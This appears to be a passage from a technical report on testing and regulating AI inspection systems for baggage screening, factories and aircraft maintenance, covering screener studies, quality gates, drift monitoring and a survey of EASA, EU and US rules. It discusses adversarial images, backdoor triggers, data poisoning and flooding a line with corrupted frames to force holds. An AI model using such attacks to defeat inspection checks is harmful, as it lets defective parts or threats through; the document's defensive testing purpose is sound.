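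The alarm system alone would have found 75%, so letting screeners overrule it made detection worse. They had some reason to distrust it, because only 12 of its 46 alarms were correct. At a real checkpoint almost every explosives alarm is false, so screeners there are probably more tempted to dismiss one.

In another experiment, Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, analysed 99 screeners and used bombs that weren't built into electronics. The alarm system again marked 75% of the bombs, but the screeners found 90% to 93%. A person can therefore raise the detection rate well above the alarm system's when the object is recognisable, or lower it well below when it isn't.

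The 2025 experiment also included alarms that marked a harmless area while a gun or knife lay elsewhere in the bag. The detection rate for knives was about 8 percentage points lower in the groups that received such alarms. An attacker might use a decoy to produce the same effect, though the experiment didn't test this.

Both studies recommend sending every alarmed bag to a secondary search, and the 2025 study adds that screeners should still examine the image. The US National Academies warn that clearing an alarmed bag is potentially dangerous, because explosives are more likely to be in bags with an alarm than in those without, and that operators need their managers' support in that decision. The factory equivalent is a hold that an inspector can't dismiss from the screen without examining the part.

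A short demonstration with fresh operators could miss a later drop in their performance. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for airport security research, describes a study in which screeners' detection fell after ten minutes when the workload was high.

### Artificial threats and covert tests

Airports use *threat image projection* to test screeners during normal work, inserting X-ray images of weapons or bombs into the images of passengers' bags. A screener who notices a threat presses a button and learns at once whether it was artificial. In a *covert test*, someone carries a real prohibited item or a simulated bomb through the checkpoint.

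In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues compared screeners' responses to artificial threats with covert test results at a European airport. The data included almost 1.2 million responses from 728 screeners over four years, and the results of 1,184 covert tests. Screeners who did better with artificial threats also did better in covert tests. Scoring one standard deviation higher on artificial threats went with almost 50% higher odds of passing a covert test, equivalent to a rise from a 79% chance of passing to about 85%.

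However, screeners found 79% of the covert items but averaged higher on artificial threats, approaching or exceeding 90% in later years. They may have improved, or learned to recognise the images. Buser and colleagues warn against assuming that a screener who scores 90% on artificial threats will find 90% of real ones.

They also calculated how many artificial threats are needed to compare screeners fairly. About 100 per screener were enough for a rough comparison in the earlier years, but 189 were needed by the last half-year, when most screeners scored highly. Covert tests are too rare for such comparisons, at about 2.5 per screener in four years.

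The airport's X-ray machines had no automated explosives detection, so these figures measure people alone. At a checkpoint with AI, the result depends on where the software inserts the artificial threat:

- If it inserts the threat before the AI runs, the test covers the AI and the screener together.
- If it inserts the threat afterwards, the AI never judges it, and the test shows how well the screener finds threats that the AI missed.
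- Under alarm-only review, a threat inserted afterwards has to go into a flagged image, or no one will see it. The score then says nothing about bags that the AI passes.

A covert test covers everything from the scanner to the manual search. Testers can also include physical attacks, for example by packing objects like those in the X-Adv study around a test knife. When an item gets through, the airport has to check the saved image and the AI's output to find out whether the scanner, the AI or the screener failed.

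### Checks while the station is running

A station that passed its trials can fail later because a lamp ages or a camera slips. An *image-quality gate* checks each picture before the model uses it. *Disturbance Reduction in Automated Inspection Systems for Enhanced Robust Image Data Collection* (Back, 2023), a master's thesis on robotic inspection of aerospace parts, describes a station that adjusts its lighting, angle and focus before taking a picture, then rejects the picture if it isn't clear and complete.

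Software can measure focus from the differences between neighbouring pixels. Four pixels might have the values 50, 50, 200 and 200 across a sharp edge, and 50, 100, 150 and 200 across a blurred one. The squared differences add up to 22,500 for the sharp edge and 7,500 for the blurred one. A smooth part has few edges and scores low even in perfect focus, so it is better to measure sharpness on the fine lines of the reference target described earlier.

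A quality gate makes the model's record look better by removing difficult pictures, so the factory should count the parts the gate holds back as well as the model's errors on the rest.

A seeded part can show whether the gate on the belt works, which a reference target can't. If the station tests itself with a cracked part every hour and a test fails, staff have to recheck everything it has passed since the last successful test, which could be 1,800 parts on a line that runs at 1,800 an hour.

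A *monitor for unfamiliar images* compares each image's numerical summary with those of the training images and holds the item if the difference is too large. The monitor is most useful with a supervised defect detector, since an anomaly detector already makes a similar comparison.

A limited search found no published miss or false-alarm rates for such monitors on a working inspection line. The closest evidence comes from DEM, which caught most altered photographs but also rejected many ordinary ones.

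Watching the average score of recent parts is simpler. Suppose the scores of good parts typically vary by 0.08, and a dim lamp lowers every score by 0.10. A drop that size isn't unusual for one part, but the average of 100 parts typically varies by only 0.008, so the same drop in the average is unmistakable. This check wouldn't reveal the supplier who altered 20 pictures among 10,000, because lowering those scores by 0.2 each changes the average by only 0.0004.

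### Retesting after a change

A test result applies to the station as it was during the test. The tests worth repeating depend on what has changed:

| Change | Tests to repeat | Can the tester use stored pictures? |
|---|---|---|
| Camera, lens or lamp | Detection trial, degraded images, colour and focus checks | No, because they came from the old equipment |
| Image library or graphics driver | Malformed images, comparison of pixels and verdicts | Yes, in their original files |
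| Model or threshold | Escapes and false rejects, attacks, any proofs | Yes, if the developers haven't trained on them |
| Controller, gate or belt speed | Lost and late verdicts, seeded parts | No, because real parts have to reach the gate |
| Screen layout or review procedure | Trials with operators | Partly, for decisions made on screen |

The tester should run the same items before and after the change and investigate every item that goes from reject to pass, as when comparing two pipelines.

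### When an attacker wants to stop the line

Holding every doubtful item prevents defective items from getting through, but it takes staff and space. Suppose a station has three independent checks, each of which wrongly holds 1% of good parts. Together they hold about 3%, which is about 53 parts an hour at a rate of 1,800. If each held part takes two minutes to inspect, two inspectors can keep up.

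Suppose an attacker on the camera network damages one frame in five. The station then holds at least 360 parts an hour, which would take 12 inspectors to check. With two inspectors and room for 50 waiting parts, the space fills in about ten minutes and the line has to stop, which may be the attacker's only goal.

It is more dangerous if the line keeps running. Managers under pressure may turn off a check, and overworked inspectors may start clearing holds without looking. The attack then lets defective items through as well as causing delay. No experiment found in the search tested this, so its likelihood is unknown.

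Several measures reduce the cost without releasing unchecked parts:

- The station can take a second picture when it refuses the first. It should do this only before the model has given a score, because a defective part that passes 5% of the time would pass at least one of three independent attempts 14% of the time.
- The software can group holds by cause. If 300 parts have the same checksum error from one camera, a technician should investigate the camera while the parts wait.
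- A spare camera on a separate network can keep the line running.
- A customer can return a supplier's whole delivery if many of its files are malformed, so that the supplier bears the cost.

The factory also needs a rule, agreed in advance, that the belt stops when the waiting area is full. A tester can rehearse the attack by damaging a fifth of the frames for an hour while running seeded defective parts along the belt. Production may slow or stop during the rehearsal, but none of the seeded parts should get past the gate.

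## Which of these tests do aviation and industrial rules require?

Public rules rarely require any of these tests by name. Some require maintenance organisations, manufacturers and airports to keep inspection equipment accurate or protect it from tampering, but they don't set an attack budget, a number of malformed files to try or a maximum escape rate. Regulators have written more specific material on machine learning, though most of it is still guidance or a proposal.

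A proposed regulation becomes binding on everyone within its scope only when the authorities adopt it. Industry standards are voluntary, but a regulator can accept one as a way of complying with a rule. Most companies then follow the standard, because they would otherwise have to persuade the regulator that their own method is as good.

### EASA's guidance on machine learning

Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper, from March 2024, isn't binding in itself. But EASA may refer to it in a certification project, so a company could have to deal with its contents before any rule exists.

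The paper has three objectives on information security:

- **IS-01:** identify the security risks that affect safety, including threats specific to machine learning.
- **IS-02:** document how the countermeasures address those risks.
- **IS-03:** verify that the countermeasures work.

EASA suggests considering evasion (adversarial inputs), poisoning (tampering with training data) and "oracle" attacks, in which someone sends chosen inputs and studies the outputs. Trail of Bits did something similar when it used test patterns to work out how Google's products resized pictures. EASA warns that an attacker can use what they learn this way to help design a more harmful attack.

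IS-01 would lead to a threat model for the supplier who delivers X-ray files of castings. Under IS-02, the customer might accept only files signed by the X-ray machine. Under IS-03, a tester would alter a signed file and check that the station holds the casting. The customer would still have to choose how many files to alter, how much to change them and how many escapes to tolerate.

EASA gives STRIP as an example of a check for poisoning. STRIP blends a picture with several others and runs the model on each blend. The model's output usually changes between blends if the picture is ordinary, but a backdoor trigger in the picture can be strong enough to keep the output the same. EASA suggests using STRIP before the model enters service, but it can reveal a trigger only if a test picture contains one, which is also true of an ordinary acceptance test.

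EASA acknowledges that no commonly recognised protection has proved effective in all cases, and that protection for a model may weaken faster than protection for ordinary aviation technology. It therefore wants systems to fail safely and securely under unforeseen attacks, which on an inspection line means giving a verdict that is safe to act on.

For tests against evasion, EASA points to its guidance on *learning assurance*, the evidence that developers trained and checked a model properly. The guidance divides a model's robustness into stability and performance in adverse conditions. A stable model's output changes little when its input changes little, which is close to the local robustness that verifiers are designed to prove. The applicant decides which changes count as small. Adverse conditions include unusual cases, such as fog in front of a camera, and adversarial ones.

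EASA is more specific about monitoring. Objective SA-02 is to identify the data the system must record in service, and SA-03 is to define metrics, target values, thresholds and evaluation periods. On the imaginary line, the metric could be the average score for each batch of 100 parts, with an alarm if that average moves by 0.03. EASA also wants organisations to protect the integrity of the recorded data, because someone who can edit the record can hide a change in the scores.

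### From guidance to rules

In November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI and guidance on how to meet them. According to EASA, the proposal responds to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Comments closed on 10 March 2026.

According to EASA, as quoted in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, organisations would have to define the conditions in which a system operates, show that the training and test data represent those conditions, and verify performance and robustness. Once the system is in service, they would have to set measurable performance indicators, detect deviations and keep traceable records.

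The proposal would also forbid safety-related systems from learning while operating. Developers could retrain a model offline and introduce the new version through a documented change. RTX says the Pratt & Whitney borescope software adapts to inspectors' feedback. The ban could affect that software if it learns during use and the rules come to cover such tools.

NPA 2025-07 is a general framework, and EASA plans a second proposal to connect it to existing aviation regulations. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that the second proposal would follow in 2026. The consultation list did not include it in late July. Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (10 September 2026) reported that EASA had yet to publish it or respond to the comments on the first.

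The second proposal matters more for inspection because it could bring the framework into maintenance rules. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for this work, lists the regulations that EASA intends to amend, including those on information security and those on continuing airworthiness, which govern maintenance. Maintenance organisations are among the affected parties.

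EASA is also revising the concept paper and opened Proposed Issue 03 for comment until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The draft adds more AI techniques and covers operations in which the human user is remote or absent. These might include a future inspection station that releases parts without human review, unlike the infrared panel inspection in Issue 02, where an inspector makes the decision.

### DO-178C and its planned companion

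DO-178C is the main standard for software on board aircraft. EASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) both accept it as a way to show that such software meets their rules. Developers derive tests from written requirements. These tests include normal cases and *robustness test cases*, which check how the software responds to abnormal inputs and conditions.

If the software accepts images from 1 to 1,920 pixels wide, normal tests would include widths of 1 and 1,920, and robustness tests would include 0 and 1,921. Other robustness tests cover corrupted data from another system, calculations that overflow, missed time limits and startup in abnormal conditions. Many rows of the borescope test table would count as robustness tests, including the false dimensions and the late frame.

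Conventional software testing works less well for adversarial images. A colour picture of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels contains about 6.2 million values. An attacker can choose a harmful combination while keeping every value between 0 and 255, so testing values just outside that range wouldn't reveal the problem. A neural network also can't be traced to requirements line by line, as ordinary code can, because no single weight corresponds to a requirement such as "find cracks longer than 1 mm".

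SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards in the US and Europe, concluded in a joint report that existing aeronautical standards were inadequate for certifying AI in safety-critical systems, according to Warwick's *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI*.

EUROCAE and SAE International are writing a standard for machine learning, which EUROCAE calls ED-324 and SAE calls ARP6983. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft between August and mid-September 2025. That August, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target publication date.

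The standard missed that date, and in late October 2026 the web page of WG-114, the EUROCAE committee responsible, still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026. A separate report on information security in aviation AI was also a draft with the same target. EUROCAE planned to publish the supporting information and use cases for ED-324 at the end of June 2027, so companies may have the standard for six months before they have this material.

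### Inspection tools on the ground

DO-178C covers software installed in aircraft, so it doesn't normally apply to a borescope workstation or a thermal camera in a hangar. ED-324 also addresses aeronautical systems on the ground, but these don't necessarily include maintenance tools.

EU and US maintenance rules cover these tools in a general way, by requiring approved repair organisations to control their inspection equipment and calibrate it to a recognised or acceptable standard. For a camera with an AI model, calibration could mean photographing reference blades with cracks of known sizes. This might reveal a failing lamp or a dirty lens, but not that someone can alter an image file to hide a crack.

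EASA (2026) described its plans more clearly in a paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific regulators. If people fully and independently verify an AI tool's output, the tool may not need *qualification*, a formal demonstration that users can rely on it. If a safety-related activity relies on the output without such verification, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk.

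Suppose software examines 500 thermal images and marks possible damage in 40. If an inspector studies all 500 without seeing the marks, the organisation could argue that the software needs no qualification. If the inspector studies only the 40, the organisation relies on the software to rule out damage in the other 460, so the software needs qualification.

If an inspector looks at all 500 images with the software's marks already on them, the check is complete but may not be independent. EASA warns that inspectors may look less carefully where the software has marked nothing. The conference paper also notes that putting a person "in the loop" isn't enough on its own, but it doesn't say how to measure independence, and it states EASA's approach rather than a rule. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* shows AI-based tools as a separate strand of work in a phase from 2024 to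 2027.

The EU's information security rules for aviation, known as Part-IS, require organisations to manage security risks that could affect flight safety. They have applied to design and production organisations since October 2025 and to maintenance organisations since February 2026. A maintenance organisation whose inspection computer is on an open network therefore has a legal reason to assess the risk, but Part-IS doesn't prescribe fuzzing or test attacks on the model.

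The FAA's public position is less detailed. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) sets out principles for approving AI, such as treating models that stay fixed after training separately from models that keep learning, but it doesn't define an attack test for inspection tools. According to Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework*, the FAA was in the group that helped develop EASA's first proposal, but that doesn't commit the FAA to the same rules.

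*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) is the final report of a three-year US research project that evaluated current ways of verifying such systems. It covers uses such as flight control and collision avoidance.

### Baggage detection

EU aviation security rules set requirements for airport screening equipment, which national authorities must approve. Italy's authority, for example, certified software for alarm-only review. The European Civil Aviation Conference, an organisation of European states, coordinates common laboratory tests. The detailed detection standards are restricted because publishing them would reveal what a scanner may miss.

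US law requires the Transportation Security Administration to certify explosive detection equipment before airports have to use it. The tests must show that the equipment can detect, under realistic conditions, the amounts and types of explosive likely to cause catastrophic damage to an airliner. The detailed standards are also not public.

Approval for detecting explosives doesn't show that software can find a knife. Public information also doesn't make clear whether either side tests detection software against objects like those in the X-Adv study. An airport can ask the supplier or the authority about this in confidence, and it can run its own covert tests.

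### When an inspection system is high-risk under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act applies its main technical requirements to *high-risk* systems. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by certain EU laws, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an independent conformity assessment. The Act also lists high-risk uses, such as border management and critical infrastructure, but the list doesn't include general factory inspection.

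Most factory inspection systems are therefore probably not high-risk, even when a missed defect could injure someone. A pacemaker is a medical device covered by the relevant laws, but a camera that checks pacemakers on a production line is a manufacturing tool and not part of the device. Software inside the pacemaker that detects a dangerous heart rhythm is much more likely to be high-risk. The European Commission published draft guidance on borderline cases in May 2026 and took comments until 23 June, according to Digital Watch's *EU publishes draft guidance on high-risk AI classification under AI Act*.

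The EU AI Act's high-risk duties apply directly to products in Section A of its first annex, such as medical devices and toys. For products in Section B, which includes civil aviation, the duties mostly take effect through the sector's own rules, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*. This is why EASA is writing its own specifications. The EU's aviation security law is also in Section B, so the Commission has to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new specifications for AI in baggage scanners.

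A 2026 amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which has applied since 27 July, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for safety components of products. According to Mondaq, systems already in service by those dates are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A factory could therefore avoid these duties by leaving an older high-risk system's design unchanged, which gives it a reason to delay improvements.

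Article 15 of the EU AI Act contains the requirements closest to the tests in the earlier sections. High-risk systems must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, which would cover many malformed images. They must also resist attempts by unauthorised people to change their outputs. Where appropriate, they must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoned training data and adversarial examples.

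Developers must declare the system's accuracy in its instructions, but Article 15 sets no minimum accuracy and specifies no test method. Two suppliers could therefore both claim to comply after tests of very different severity, as with ISO/IEC 24029-2.

A European standard may narrow that gap. iTeh's *prEN 18282* describes a draft that covers the same attacks as Article 15, in nearly the same words, and is meant to provide objective criteria for deciding whether a countermeasure achieves its goal. If the criteria include the attacker's knowledge and the size of the permitted changes, buyers could compare suppliers much more easily.

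In the US, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes voluntary guidance on attacks against machine learning, including evasion and poisoning. A manufacturer can use terms from this guidance in a purchase contract to require tests that the law doesn't.

### Cameras, machines and medicines

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most products that connect to a network, so a smart camera is much more likely to fall under it than under the AI Act's high-risk rules. Under the law as adopted, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026, with an early warning within 24 hours. The remaining duties start on 11 December 2027. They include selling products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, testing their security regularly and providing security updates during a support period.

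These duties address the problem Nozomi found with the Cognex cameras, which had known vulnerabilities and no planned patches. But most of the duties won't apply to cameras sold before December 2027 unless someone substantially modifies them, so the law may not cover the cameras that most need updates.

The Act requires "effective and regular" security tests. It does not prescribe fuzzing, but fuzzing the camera's decoder would be an obvious way to carry them out. The Act applies less clearly to an adversarial image that makes the model miss a scratch, because the camera's software may have no vulnerability in the ordinary sense.

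The EU Machinery Regulation, due to apply from January 2027, protects people from hazards created by the machine itself. For example, if a camera is used to stop a robot arm when a worker reaches into the inspection cell, the control system must withstand foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard. The regulation probably doesn't cover the same camera's failure to detect a cracked bracket, because that danger arises later and away from the machine.

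Social Europe's opinion article *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* objects that the Digital Omnibus removed machinery from the AI Act's directly applicable high-risk duties. The Commission has until August 2028 to add AI safeguards to the machinery rules, and the article argues that this leaves a gap in the meantime. The gap is only partial, because the Machinery Regulation already requires independent assessment of some safety components that use self-evolving machine learning.

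The proposal closest to ordinary inspection is the EU's draft Annex 22 to its good manufacturing practice rules for medicines. It covers AI models that affect product quality, which could include one that checks images of tablets or vials. The public consultation closed in October 2025, according to Osborne Clarke's *Life Sciences and Healthcare*. Manufacturers should check whether a final text has replaced the draft before relying on its details.

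The draft requires test data that represent the full range of expected inputs and that developers haven't used in training. The model has to perform at least as well as the process it replaces. If human inspectors find 95% of cracked tablets, a model that finds 93% would fail. This is the closest any of these texts comes to setting a pass mark. To apply it, a manufacturer first has to measure how well its inspectors perform, which many may never have done.

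The draft also limits critical uses to models that don't change in service and that always give the same output for the same input. When a model's confidence is low, the manufacturer should consider having the system report "undecided", which corresponds to a hold, instead of guessing. After approval, the manufacturer has to monitor the model's performance and check that new images still resemble those it was tested on. The draft doesn't require adversarial tests.

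### Matching the rules to the tests

In the table, "goal" means that the text states an aim but no test method or pass mark. "Method" means that the text describes what to test or measure, but the organisation sets the pass mark unless the table gives one. A dash means that the text has no specific requirement for that kind of test.

| Rule or standard | Status | Malformed input | Adversarial input | Degraded image | Monitoring in service |
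|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Guidance | Goal: fail safely | Method: test adversarial cases | Method: test adverse conditions | Method: set metrics, thresholds and periods |
| NPA 2025-07 | Proposal | Goal: handle data outside the operating conditions | Goal: robustness | Goal: robustness | Method: set indicators and detect deviations |
| DO-178C | Voluntary standard that regulators accept for airborne software | Method: abnormal values, data and timing | – | – | – |
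| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft voluntary standard | Not final | Not final | Not final | Not final |
| EU and US rules on maintenance tools | Binding | – | – | Goal: accurate equipment | Goal: regular calibration |
| Part-IS | Binding in the EU | Goal: manage security risks | Goal: manage security risks | – | Goal: detect security incidents |
| Baggage equipment approval | Binding, with restricted standards | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public |
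| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Binding, but product duties start in August 2028 | Goal: resist errors and faults | Goal: prevent and detect attacks | Goal: resist faults in the surroundings | Goal: consistent performance |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Binding, with most duties from December 2027 | Goal: regular security tests | – | – | Method: report exploited flaws, first within 24 hours |
| Machinery Regulation | Binding from January 2027 | Goal: no hazard from the machine | Goal: no hazard from the machine | – | – |
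| Draft Annex 22 for medicines | Proposal when consultation closed | – | – | Method: representative test data; at least as good as the old process | Method: track performance and changes in the images |
| prEN 18282 | Draft voluntary standard | – | Method promised: criteria for countermeasures | – | – |
| NIST guidance | Voluntary | – | Method: types of attack and countermeasures | – | – |
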